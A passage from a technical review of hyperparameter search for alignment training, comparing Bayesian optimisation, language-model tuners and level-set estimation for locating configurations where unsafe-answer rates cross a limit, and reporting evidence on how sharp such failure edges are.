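Turner, Eriksson and colleagues organised the largest comparison, the black-box optimisation challenge at NeurIPS 2020, and analysed it in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021). They wanted to change how researchers commonly tune hyperparameters. A survey they cite found that only 7% of papers at NeurIPS 2019 tuned them with anything other than manual tuning, grids or random search.

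Sixty-five teams submitted search programs. The final test had 60 hidden tuning problems, each combining a standard machine-learning model, a dataset and a measure of error. For every problem, a program could propose eight configurations in each of 16 rounds, or 128 in all. The organisers repeated each search 30 times, and 100 times for the top 20 teams. A score of 0 meant doing no better than one random guess on average, and 100 meant finding the best known configuration every time.

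Sixty-one of the 65 teams beat random search, and all of the top 20 used some form of surrogate model. The table shows some of the scores and the number of random draws needed to match them.

| Search method, with 128 runs | Score | Random draws needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team (Huawei Noah's Ark Lab) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| TuRBO, a local Bayesian method | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Scikit-Optimize, with a Gaussian process | 88.1 | 2,114 |
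| Hyperopt, with TPE | 82.4 | 477 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

The winner was therefore about 121 times as efficient as random search. The factor is so large partly because random search improves slowly once it has found a fairly good configuration. It would score 80.0 with 288 draws but would need almost ten times as many to reach 88.9. A lab that uses a standard package should expect a smaller advantage, such as the factor of 3.7 for TPE.

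This still seems to conflict with the view in Google's tuning guide that adaptive methods rarely beat an evenly spread search with twice as many runs. That is probably partly because Google's advice applies especially to mostly parallel runs, whereas the challenge gave each program 16 rounds to learn from. Adaptive methods also help less when there is little room for improvement. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on eight classification tasks. After 40 runs, average accuracy was 90.0% for random search, 90.1% for TPE and 89.9% for a Gaussian process. On most of these tasks, a sensible default did about as well.

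The challenge scored each search only on the best configuration it found. A search that did its last 100 runs close together would score as well as one that spread them over the whole space, if both found the same best result. Turner and colleagues point out that the problems also had a single objective and no constraints. The challenge is therefore strong evidence that adaptive search finds good configurations, but it did not test how many failure regions a search would discover.

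### Language models as tuners

A language model can also propose the next configuration. Its training data probably describes many training runs, so it may be able to suggest a reasonable learning rate before the first result. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues released a tool of this kind, LLMTuna, in October 2026 as part of *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. At each step, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their experiments) receives a description of every hyperparameter, a summary of the training code and the results of all earlier trials with their configurations. It returns one new configuration. Under its instructions, every proposal should "either improve the best or teach you something specific". The search stops after 30 trials, or sooner if five proposals in a row bring no real improvement.

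Stern and colleagues compared LLMTuna with Optuna's TPE on one pretraining task, starting both from the same configuration. They measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 on its tenth trial. TPE reached 0.9808 on its 22nd and did not improve in its last eight trials. They ran only one search with each method, so the result could partly be luck.

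*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of nine methods for tuning 14 hyperparameters of a small language model. The team gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and three repetitions. Many configurations crashed because they needed too much memory. The team assigned each crash a loss of 100, compared with about 1 for a successful run, to steer the search methods away from such configurations.

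| Method | Average best loss | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 values | 0.9904 | 1% |

CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws configurations from a normal distribution and repeatedly adjusts its centre, size and shape. Centaur, the hybrid, gives these quantities to a language model, which can replace the configuration CMA-ES proposes in 30% of the trials. Centaur did best even though the language model alone did worse than the classical methods. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) similarly uses a language model to design the components of a reward function and Bayesian optimisation to set their weights, because language models were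 worse at the numerical part.

Rodrigues and colleagues found that a language model's early lead can come from its starting configuration. Their language-model tuner, like earlier ones, began with a fixed default, which reached 88.7% accuracy before the model had proposed anything. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku's own proposals added 0.40 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing on held-out data. Random search caught up by the fifth run when it started from the same default. The starting configuration can't explain LLMTuna's lead, because TPE started from the same one in that test. The number of trials may matter more. LLMTuna's test ended at 30 trials, while Ferreira and colleagues allowed most methods 300 or more, enough for a classical method to make up for lacking a language model's prior knowledge.

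Stronger models may also change the ranking. When models edited the training code directly, the loss fell from 0.9814 with Qwen3.5-27B to 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, which matched TPE. Some agents, such as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, now design new training methods instead of only tuning existing ones.

Prior knowledge can make a tuner worse at mapping failures. In the table, Qwen3.5-27B almost never ran out of memory because it quickly settled in a narrow area, and it hardly improved on the starting loss of about 0.991. On one of Rodrigues and colleagues' tasks, the classical methods found configurations 6 to 9 points better than the default, while the language model kept proposing reasonable settings close to the default and never found the better ones. A lab's own engineers are likely to know the same reasonable settings, so a tuner like this would mostly explore where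 they had already looked.

### Cliffs, neglected areas and many dimensions

Bayesian optimisation depends on a smooth surface. Chen and colleagues state the assumption that small changes in the mixture should cause small changes in the score. Suppose the unsafe-answer rate jumps from 2% to 40% at some learning rate. Like the quadratic model, a Gaussian process with a long length scale will smooth this jump into a gradual rise, and its uncertainty estimates may be far too small. A short length scale can follow the jump more closely, but it also makes the surrogate more uncertain in the flat areas, so the lab needs many more runs.

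One reply is to use a different kernel. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) gives a common one, the Matérn 5/2 kernel. If $d$ is the distance between two configurations and $u = \sqrt{5}\,d/\ell$, it is

$$k = s^2\,e^{-u}\left(1 + u + \tfrac{1}{3}u^2\right)$$

The Matérn kernel allows rougher surfaces than the squared exponential kernel does, but still no jumps. Random forests can represent jumps, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they may suit discontinuous functions better. TuRBO, the strongest ready-made method in the 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge, fits its surrogate only in a limited region around the best result, so an abrupt change elsewhere doesn't distort the fit. Six of the top ten teams used TuRBO. Turner and colleagues think this may be because hyperparameter landscapes are often not smooth, or because TuRBO was the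 best example they had given the teams.

The surrogate can also misrepresent chance variation between seeds. If most seeds of a configuration give a safe model and a few give a very unsafe one, the results don't follow a normal distribution. *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards* (2026) replaces the single Gaussian process with a mixture of many, which can describe such results.

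A more serious problem for mapping is that the search rarely samples areas where the surrogate predicts no improvement. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example, where one end of the range stays under-sampled despite high uncertainty. This doesn't harm the search for the maximum, because the surrogate correctly predicts that it lies elsewhere. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, TPE ran out of memory about 35 times per search and random search about 320 times. Avoiding these crashes was a major reason for TPE's success, but the random runs would reveal much more about which configurations crash.

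A lab can correct for this by reserving a fixed share of every batch for random or evenly spread configurations, or by choosing a large $\kappa$ so that uncertainty counts for more. Always running the configuration with the greatest uncertainty produces a nearly evenly spread design. Mixing methods is easy and need not hurt the search for the best configuration. The second-placed team in the 2020 challenge took half of its proposals from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, and scored higher than either did alone.

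The remaining objection is that the number of runs needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit of ordinary Bayesian optimisation at about ten hyperparameters. Their remedy works when the effective dimension $d_e$ is low. They draw a random matrix $A$ with $D$ rows, one per hyperparameter, and $d \ge d_e$ columns, then search over $d$-dimensional points $z$ and train the configurations $x = Az$. They prove that, with probability 1, every value the response can take also occurs somewhere in this smaller space. For example, if only one of two hyperparameters matters, a search along the diagonal, where both change together, covers every value of the one that matters.

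The guarantee applies when the hyperparameters have unlimited ranges. In practice each range has limits, and a configuration outside them has to be moved to the nearest allowed one. The smaller space then contains the optimum only with a probability that depends on how large the lab makes that space. The lab must also choose $d$ with every response in mind, because a hyperparameter that has no effect on capability may still affect safety. Most alignment searches vary too few hyperparameters to need this method, though a search over the shares of dozens of datasets might need it.

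### The 64-run example

In the invented example, suppose the lab uses Bayesian optimisation to lower over-refusal. It starts with 16 random runs and chooses the other 48 adaptively. Suppose also that the 48 runs all end up within 0.1 of the best configuration on every hyperparameter. A pocket's band overlaps that stretch with a probability of at most $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The chances of hitting pockets A and B are therefore at most

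$$1 - 0.96^{16}(1 - 0.5^2) \approx 0.61, \qquad 1 - 0.992^{16}(1 - 0.5^3) \approx 0.23$$

compared with 93% and 40% for 64 random draws. If the lab makes half of the 64 runs random, the upper limits rise to 80% and 32%.

The adaptive search is far more likely than random sampling to reveal any pocket right next to the configuration that the lab will use. The adaptive runs cover a neighbourhood around that configuration that fills only $0.2^5 = 0.00032$ of the space, so 64 random draws would put an average of 0.02 runs there.

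In a more realistic version, the unsafe-answer rate would start to rise outside a pocket. A search with safety constraints would detect the rise and sample elsewhere, often before any run failed. A lab that wants to find the edge can keep the same surrogate and change the acquisition function to favour configurations whose predicted unsafe rate is close to the limit.

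## Searching for the edge of the failure region

When somebody wants to double the learning rate or replace half the safety data with coding examples, a safety team has to judge whether the model will still be safe. The team can judge this from a map of where the unsafe-answer rate crosses its limit, but not from a record of the best configuration.

Such a map also needs less information than a full response surface. If the limit is 5% unsafe answers, the team has to know which configurations exceed it, but not whether a hopeless one gives 40% or 60%. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) argue that configurations far from the edge are less interesting, however uncertain the predictions for them are.

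With a single hyperparameter, a lab can find the edge by bisection. Suppose a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ gives a safe model and $10^{-4}$ an unsafe one. The lab tries $10^{-5}$, keeps the half of the range that has one safe end and one unsafe end, and repeats. Six runs narrow the range containing the edge from a factor of 100 to about 1.07. With two or more hyperparameters, the edge is a curve or a surface, and no pair of runs can bracket all of it, so the lab has to spread its runs along the edge while still locating it.

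### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation sorts every candidate configuration into those whose response lies above a limit and those whose response doesn't. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, describe a version that uses a Gaussian process, the usual surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The surrogate predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each candidate, which give an interval

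$$\mu(x) \pm \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

A configuration counts as within the limit $L$ if its whole interval lies below $L$, and as a failure if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise it stays unclassified, and the next run goes to the unclassified configuration whose classification is most uncertain.

Under the surrogate, a configuration meets the limit $L$ with probability $\Phi((L-\mu)/\sigma)$. There are several ways to measure doubt about whether it does. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines the confidence of a classification as the difference between the probabilities of lying above and below the limit, which is 0 when the two are equally likely and 1 when the classification is certain.

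Always running the configuration with the lowest confidence seems natural, but Bryan and colleagues found that it gets stuck. Once the search finds a point near the edge, it keeps choosing points close by, because they remain near a coin toss however often the lab tests them. Always running the configuration with the largest $\sigma$ avoids this, but it covers the whole space, including areas far from the edge. Their straddle rule combines the two ideas and picks the configuration with the highest value of

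$$\text{straddle}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - L|$$

Suppose the limit is 5% and the lab is choosing between three configurations:

| Configuration | Predicted unsafe-answer rate | Chance of misclassifying it | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.2 ± 0.3% | 25% | 0.39 |
| Q | 8.0 ± 2.5% | 12% | 1.90 |
| R | 20 ± 5% | 0.1% | −5.20 |

The lowest-confidence rule picks P, which the lab already knows well. The largest-uncertainty rule picks R, which almost certainly fails. The straddle rule picks Q. The straddle score is negative when the limit lies outside the 95% interval, as it does for R.

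Bryan and colleagues tested these rules on an artificial function of two variables, whose edge consists of several winding pieces. The straddle rule needed 106 runs to classify 99% of test points correctly, compared with 207 for the largest-uncertainty rule and 617 for random sampling. A version of the lowest-confidence rule had not reached 99% after 10,000 runs. With four variables and a target of 95%, the straddle rule took 1,265 runs and random sampling took 6,254. No lab can afford that many full-size training runs. A lab with 64 runs and five hyperparameters should therefore expect a coarse map, or trace the edge in only two or three of the hyperparameters.

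For its real application, the team searched seven cosmological parameters for combinations that fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background. An earlier grid of 5.6 million points had none in one of the three regions that fit. The straddle search put 5,488 points in that region while using about a tenth as many points in total. However, it started from several hundred thousand existing random points, so random sampling may have found that region before the straddle search began.

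The lab can train configurations in parallel while losing little accuracy if it chooses each batch carefully. A Gaussian process's uncertainty, $\sigma$, depends on which configurations have been run and not on their results, so the lab can pick one configuration, update $\sigma$ as if that run had finished, and then pick the next. In tests by Gotovos and colleagues, choosing batches of 30 this way did only slightly worse than choosing points one at a time. Taking the 30 points with the highest straddle scores at once did much worse, because many of them were close together.

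### What the guarantee requires

Gotovos and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their algorithm, which uses almost the same score as the straddle rule but with $\kappa$ in place of 1.96. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the finished map is $\varepsilon$-accurate, meaning that it classifies every candidate correctly for some limit within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. If the limit is 5% and $\varepsilon$ is one point, only configurations with a true rate between 4% and 6% can end up on the wrong side. For $d$ hyperparameters and a squared exponential kernel, the algorithm finishes once the number of runs $T$ satisfies

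$$\frac{T}{(\log T)^{d+2}} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ depends on $\delta$, the kernel and the space. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound on the number of runs by more than four.

The proof assumes a finite list of candidates, normally distributed chance variation, and a response surface drawn at random from a Gaussian process whose kernel the lab knows. In practice, a lab has to estimate the kernel from the same few runs it uses for the map. The theorem also requires very wide intervals. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, its formula gives $\kappa \approx 6.1$ by the 64th run, so few configurations would be classified.

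Gotovos and colleagues consider their bound conservative and used $\kappa = 3$ in their experiments. On measurements of internet delays and of algae in Lake Zurich, their algorithm and the straddle rule performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the largest-uncertainty rule. Results like these are a better reason to use level-set estimation than the theorem, which can certify a lab's map only if its assumptions hold.

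### Expanding from a configuration known to be safe

Level-set estimation involves deliberately training some models on the wrong side of the limit. In most alignment experiments this is harmless, because the lab tests the model, records the result and doesn't release it. But a bad run could do harm if, during training, the model learns from conversations with real users or acts on real computer systems.

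*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, a method for problems where every trial has to stay within a safety limit. One of its examples is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can hurt the patient.

SafeOpt starts from at least one configuration that the lab knows to be safe. It assumes that the response can't change by more than a known amount $g$ per unit of distance. If $u(x)$ is the upper end of the interval at a safe configuration $x$, the method also accepts every configuration $x'$ for which

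$$u(x) + g\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \le L$$

Suppose the limit is 5%, the upper end at the lab's usual recipe is 2%, and the rate can rise by at most 10 points per unit of distance. SafeOpt then accepts every configuration within 0.3 of the recipe. If a run 0.3 away has an upper end of 3%, every configuration within 0.2 of that run becomes acceptable too. At each step, SafeOpt runs the most uncertain of the accepted configurations that might extend the safe set or turn out to be the best.

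Sui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SafeOpt is very likely to keep every run within the limit and to end close to the best configuration it can reach safely. In a test on recorded responses from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the settings it could reach, while an ordinary Bayesian search soon chose unsafe settings.

However, SafeOpt can't cross a band of failures to reach a safe region on the other side. *BOATS* (2024) shows this on a problem with two safe ranges, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting is 14, but a search that starts in the first range never reaches it. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that the problem affects any method that relies on a standard Gaussian process to certify safety. Far from the finished runs, the surrogate's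 predictions return to its prior and are too uncertain for the method to accept any configuration. In their example, the method could accept only configurations within about 0.56 of a finished run, but the second safe region was more than 0.7 away.

One partial remedy, used by Li, Duennbier and colleagues, is to add data from a related earlier task, which for an alignment lab might mean runs on smaller models. Another is to stop a trial before it fails. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot try uncertain settings and switch to a safe backup controller when it gets close to danger. A lab could do something similar by testing the model during training and stopping the run if the results get worse. This works only if the tests reveal the failure before the model does harm.

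SafeOpt's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reports that earlier implementations replaced the proven interval widths with a rule of thumb, usually $\kappa = 2$, which voids the guarantee. In the paper's simulations, such rules could lead to unsafe trials. The proven widths require a bound on a measure of the surface's complexity, and engineers have no established way to obtain that bound.

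Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt that needs only $g$ and a limit on the noise. For a robot, physics may supply a value for $g$, but alignment training has no comparable theory of how fast the unsafe-answer rate can rise with the learning rate. If the rate jumps sharply at the edge, any moderate value of $g$ is too low, and SafeOpt may accept configurations beyond the edge. SafeOpt is a sensible precaution when a bad run would be dangerous, provided the lab takes small steps, but it is a poor way to map failures.

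### Choosing by margin

Knowing where the edge lies can also change which configuration a lab chooses for its product. Suppose one recipe has 4% over-refusal but breaks the limit on unsafe answers if the learning rate rises by 10%. Another has 5% over-refusal and stays safe even if the learning rate doubles. The second is the better choice if the next training will use a new dataset or a new base model. A configuration's margin is its distance to the nearest failure,

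$$m(x) = \min_{x' \in F} \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $F$ is the failure region. A lab can set a minimum margin and choose the best configuration that has it. The margin depends on how the lab scales the hyperparameters, so a unit should stand for a change of roughly equal likelihood on every axis.

Rosenthal chose settings in this way in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (July 2026). Rosenthal varied the sampling settings of a finished language model, Nemotron-3-Super, and did no alignment training. The model supervised a simulated distillation column and proposed new purity targets every five minutes.

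The experiment tested every combination of five temperatures (which control how random the model's word choices are), three values of top-p (a cut-off for unlikely words) and three reasoning settings. Each of the 45 combinations had five seeds, for 225 runs in total. With reasoning off, the control error was close to zero at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Performance dropped sharply at 0.8, and at 1.0 it was unstable unless the model reasoned first.

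Rosenthal chose 0.3 because 0.6 was close to the edge of the failure region and 0 might have made the model repeat itself. Ten seeds at 0.3 gave errors that agreed to seven significant figures.

Alignment results usually vary far more between seeds than in this experiment, and each run costs far more. The grid also locates the cliff only to somewhere between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, so the chosen setting of 0.3 has a margin of between 0.3 and 0.5. Still, the cliff is the reason to prefer 0.3 over 0.6, since the control error was close to zero at both temperatures.

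In a later experiment, an automatic safety check intervened 590 times. Rosenthal attributes 534 of these interventions to purity targets set exactly on a safety limit, where the slightest overshoot broke the limit. The proposed remedy, not yet tested, is to set targets inside the limit by about the size of the usual overshoot. An alignment lab could similarly aim for 3% unsafe answers when its limit is 5%, and base the gap on how much its results vary between seeds.

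### An arbitrary limit and unshippable models

The choice between a 4% and a 5% limit is arbitrary, and a search aimed at one limit leaves fewer runs near others. If the lab fits the surrogate to the measured rates instead of to passes and failures, it can redraw the edge for a new limit without further training, though less precisely. The exact limit hardly matters where the rate jumps sharply. If it jumps from 2% to 40%, for example, every limit in between gives the same edge.

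Some limits are naturally defined relative to the maximum, such as keeping at least 95% of the best capability score. Gotovos and colleagues extend their method to these limits, but the search then has to find the maximum as well, and their bound on the number of runs rises up to fourfold. A simple adaptation of the straddle rule settled on a wrong estimate of the maximum and never recovered.

A more practical complaint is that runs near the edge use compute on models that nobody will ship. Some of these runs don't improve the map either, because when a configuration is almost exactly on the limit, it can be unclear which side it falls on even after many runs. *An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a tolerance band around the limit. It scores each configuration by the smallest of three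 probabilities: that its response is above the limit, that it is below the limit, and that it is outside the band. Once the surrogate assigns a fairly high probability to the response being inside the band, the score drops and the search moves to other configurations.

With a band from 4.5% to 5.5%, configuration P in the earlier table scores 0.17 and Q scores 0.12, so P is still the first to run. If running it cuts P's standard deviation to 0.2 points and leaves its mean unchanged, P's score falls to 0.07 and Q is next. The search can stop when the candidates' scores add up to less than, say, 0.05. If the surrogate is right, the map then has at least a 95% probability of being accurate within the tolerance.

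The complaint is fair for a lab that will use a recipe only once. A lab that keeps adjusting the same recipe benefits more from the map. It can save runs by tracing only the part of the edge closest to that recipe, since that part determines how far the recipe is from failing.

### Finding a pocket before tracing it

A lab can't trace the edge of an isolated pocket until a run has landed in it or near enough to show a rise in unsafe answers. Suppose every run so far has given about 1% unsafe answers and the limit is 5%. The straddle score is then about $1.96\,\sigma - 4$ everywhere, so the rule picks the most uncertain configuration. It behaves like an evenly spread design and is no better at finding the pocket. It may be worse, because Bryan and colleagues warn that it can sample the outer boundary of the space too heavily.

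*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore mixes the two approaches, drawing each new point uniformly at random with a fixed probability and otherwise choosing it by the straddle rule. The surrogate is fitted to pass-or-fail labels, coded 0 and 1, and the edge is where its prediction equals 0.5. If the failures are scattered, the lab can group them into clusters and outline each cluster separately.

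Cliffs also make the search harder. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that level-set methods based on Gaussian processes are meant for continuous responses, and compares them with methods that learn the classes directly. The straddle rule still works when the response jumps, but it needs more runs. In tests by Bryan and colleagues, it took 963 runs to reach 99% accuracy on a discontinuous function of two variables, about nine times as many as on the smooth one. The largest-uncertainty rule needed 4,306 runs on the same discontinuous function.

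### The 64-run example

In the invented example, results change abruptly at the edge of each pocket and don't vary by chance, so the lab can trace the edges by bisection. Suppose the lab draws random configurations until one lands in pocket A, which takes 25 runs on average. This ignores the chance that a run hits pocket B first.

The lab returns to the failed configuration and moves each hyperparameter in turn by half its range, in whichever direction there is room. Three of these five runs fail again, and the two that pass show which hyperparameters bound the failure region. Each of these two hyperparameters has two edges, and each edge lies within 0.5 of the failed run. Four more runs per edge, each halving the interval that contains it, locate the edge to within about 0.03. Finding all four edges therefore takes $5 + 4 \times 4 = 21$ runs.

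This leaves 43 runs for random sampling. The chance that at least one of them lands in pocket A is

$$1 - 0.96^{43} \approx 0.83$$

If none does, the lab can keep drawing at random, so its overall chance of finding pocket A is still 93%, though it may not have enough runs left to finish the outline. Tracing pocket A lowers the chance of discovering pocket B from 40% with all 64 runs random to 29% with 43.

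## Are good regions narrow, and are their edges sharp?

The pockets in the invented example have perfectly sharp edges. If the unsafe-answer rate instead starts to rise some way outside a pocket, a run can reveal the pocket without landing in it.

Suppose the rise begins at a distance $w$ from each edge of a band, and the safety test is precise enough to detect it. A band of width 0.2 then acts like one of width $0.2 + 2w$, as long as it isn't close to the end of its range. For 64 random draws, this gives:

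| Distance $w$ at which the rise begins | Chance of missing pocket A | Chance of missing pocket B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (abrupt edge) | 7% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 1.5% |

The shape of the edge therefore matters more than most differences between designs. The quadratic model and Bayesian optimisation also work better when the slopes are gentle. Without gentle slopes, a lab can find failures only by covering the space.

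A good region's width is separate from the sharpness of its edges. A region can be wide with sharp edges, or narrow with gentle slopes on every side. A lab may struggle to find a narrow region, and a lab already inside a good region would get no warning before crossing a sharp edge.

### A simple shape near the optimum

The best evidence for smoothness comes from Lourie and colleagues. They trained 1,024 random configurations for each of three tasks: pretraining a small Llama model with 33 million parameters, fine-tuning the language model DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and training the image classifier ResNet18. The ranges were wide, with the learning rate alone varying by a factor of 1,000 for DeBERTaV3 and 10,000 for the other two.

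The researchers worked out what scores a random search should produce if a surface has a simple shape near its best point, then checked whether the real scores matched. They didn't try to draw the surfaces, which had between five and eight dimensions.

The derivation starts from the best configuration $x_*$, where the average loss has its minimum $f_{\min}$. The surface is level there, so close by only its curvature matters:

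$$f(x) \approx f_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_*)^\top H (x - x_*)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvatures. The configurations with a loss of at most $y$ fill an ellipsoid around $x_*$, whose width in each curved direction is proportional to $\sqrt{y - f_{\min}}$. If the surface curves in $\gamma$ directions and is flat in the rest, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to that width multiplied by itself $\gamma$ times. Random draws cover a small area about evenly, so the share of draws with a loss of at most $y$ is

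$$F(y) = c\,(y - f_{\min})^{\gamma/2}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Real scores also vary with the seed. Lourie and colleagues add normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere and call the result the noisy quadratic distribution.

It fitted the best 44% of the scores for Llama, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. A random search therefore usually enters the simple region within its first few runs. The share was smaller for other image classifiers, at 18% for AlexNet and 20% for ConvNext. The exact shares depend on judgement, because the team chose by eye where the fit begins.

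The estimated $\gamma$ was 1 for two versions of DeBERTa, tuned over five hyperparameters, and 2 for three image classifiers, tuned over seven. This number largely determines how wide a good region is. Suppose half of all configurations have an error rate within one percentage point of the best. The share within a tenth of a point would then be 16% when $\gamma = 1$, 5% when $\gamma = 2$ and 0.16% when $\gamma = 5$.

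The assumption about noise held only for good configurations. The team ranked the ResNet18 configurations, picked eight evenly spaced from poor to best, and retrained each 128 times. The poorest one's results were not normally distributed and varied more than those of the good ones. From the third-poorest up, the standard deviation stayed at about 0.12 percentage points of error. A single run is therefore least reliable in bad regions, which a map of failures has to describe.

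A lab that has made random draws can use this result directly. From 48 runs per task, Lourie and colleagues estimated how much the score would improve with further searching, with confidence bands that extended past the 48th run. Bands that assumed nothing about the shape became useless after eight runs.

Other evidence supports this. Lourie and colleagues cite Pushak and Hoos (2022), who found that loss surfaces in automated machine learning often have a single optimum and are sometimes even convex. In a modest example from alignment training, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* varied the two hyperparameters of its own method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found the performance "rather predictable". However, one of those hyperparameters and the KL coefficient still needed tuning in the experiments with human-feedback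 rewards.

### What the fit leaves open

The noisy quadratic can fit the distribution of scores well even when a band of failures separates two good regions. Lourie and colleagues point out that several equally good optima would produce the same formula, because the volumes of their ellipsoids add up. A good fit therefore does not show that the good configurations form one connected region.

The proof also assumes a smooth surface whose minimum lies inside the search range. Alignment training may not meet either condition. In the Apertus 1.5 and Mahadik grids, the best value of at least one hyperparameter was at the end of its range. An unsafe-answer rate also can't fall below zero, so its surface may be flat across many configurations at the lowest rates instead of curving up from a single minimum.

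The theory also describes each response only near its own optimum. For unsafe answers, the optimum may be a model that refuses everything. Even if the surface is simple around that model, the lab learns nothing from this about the area where it wants to work.

### Where training breaks down

Lourie and colleagues contrast their result with that of Sohl-Dickstein (2024), who found a fractal-like boundary between hyperparameters that let neural networks train successfully and those that don't. A fractal boundary shows new detail at every scale, so successes and failures can alternate along a short line. Bisection would still find a crossing, but there might be many others nearby.

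This is the most extreme evidence for jagged edges, but it matters least for safety tests because it concerns whether training works at all. A lab can usually see from the loss curve that training has diverged, and it can avoid the problem by staying well away from the boundary.

In a more troubling kind of breakdown, training looks normal. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares pairs of supervised fine-tuning configurations to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while it learns a new task. The table gives changes in percentage points.

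| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | $10^{-5}$ | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen 7B, using tools | $10^{-5}$ | 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |

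For the Llama models, the earlier abilities include resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful prompts. The two configurations in each pair perform similarly on the new task, and a lab that looked only at that task would choose the one that does more damage to earlier abilities in two of the three cases.

These pairs show how large the damage can be but not how suddenly it begins, because both hyperparameters change by a large factor. Joshi and colleagues ran a finer sweep of seven learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ on the Qwen model, measuring performance on three new tasks and nine categories of earlier abilities. They called a loss of more than 2 points mild forgetting and one of more than 12 points catastrophic. On the chemistry and tool-use tasks, some learning rates that scored within 3 points of the best on the new task caused catastrophic forgetting.

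The evidence for a sharp threshold is still coarse. Neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and a steady decline over a doubling of the learning rate would look much the same as a cliff. The team also chose the 2-point and 12-point limits itself.

The sweep suggests that forgetting mostly worsens as the learning rate rises. Joshi and colleagues tested a search, similar to bisection, that moves to lower learning rates if forgetting exceeds 2 points and to higher ones otherwise. Applied to their finished runs, it needed four configurations per task instead of 21. It found the best overall configuration on two tasks and one 2.7 points worse on the third, a set of bar-exam questions.

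The edge looked sharper on some tests than on others. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, including both safety tests, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. A lab that tracked only multiple-choice benchmarks would have mistaken the edge for a gentle slope.

Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task noticeably separated the catastrophic runs from the others, so the lab has to test the finished models to find this edge. It may not need many tests, because most abilities declined together. Testing only three of the nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful prompts) led to the same choice of configurations on all three tasks as testing all nine.

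The sharpness of the edge also depends on the training method. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the target answer. On all three tasks, self-distillation had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting. A lab can therefore sometimes make the edge less sharp by changing the method, although self-distillation also caused catastrophic forgetting at some learning rates.

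### Regularisation that is too weak or too strong

Penalties against drift usually work best in an intermediate range. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people rated InstructGPT poorly when the KL coefficient was 0 or 2, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

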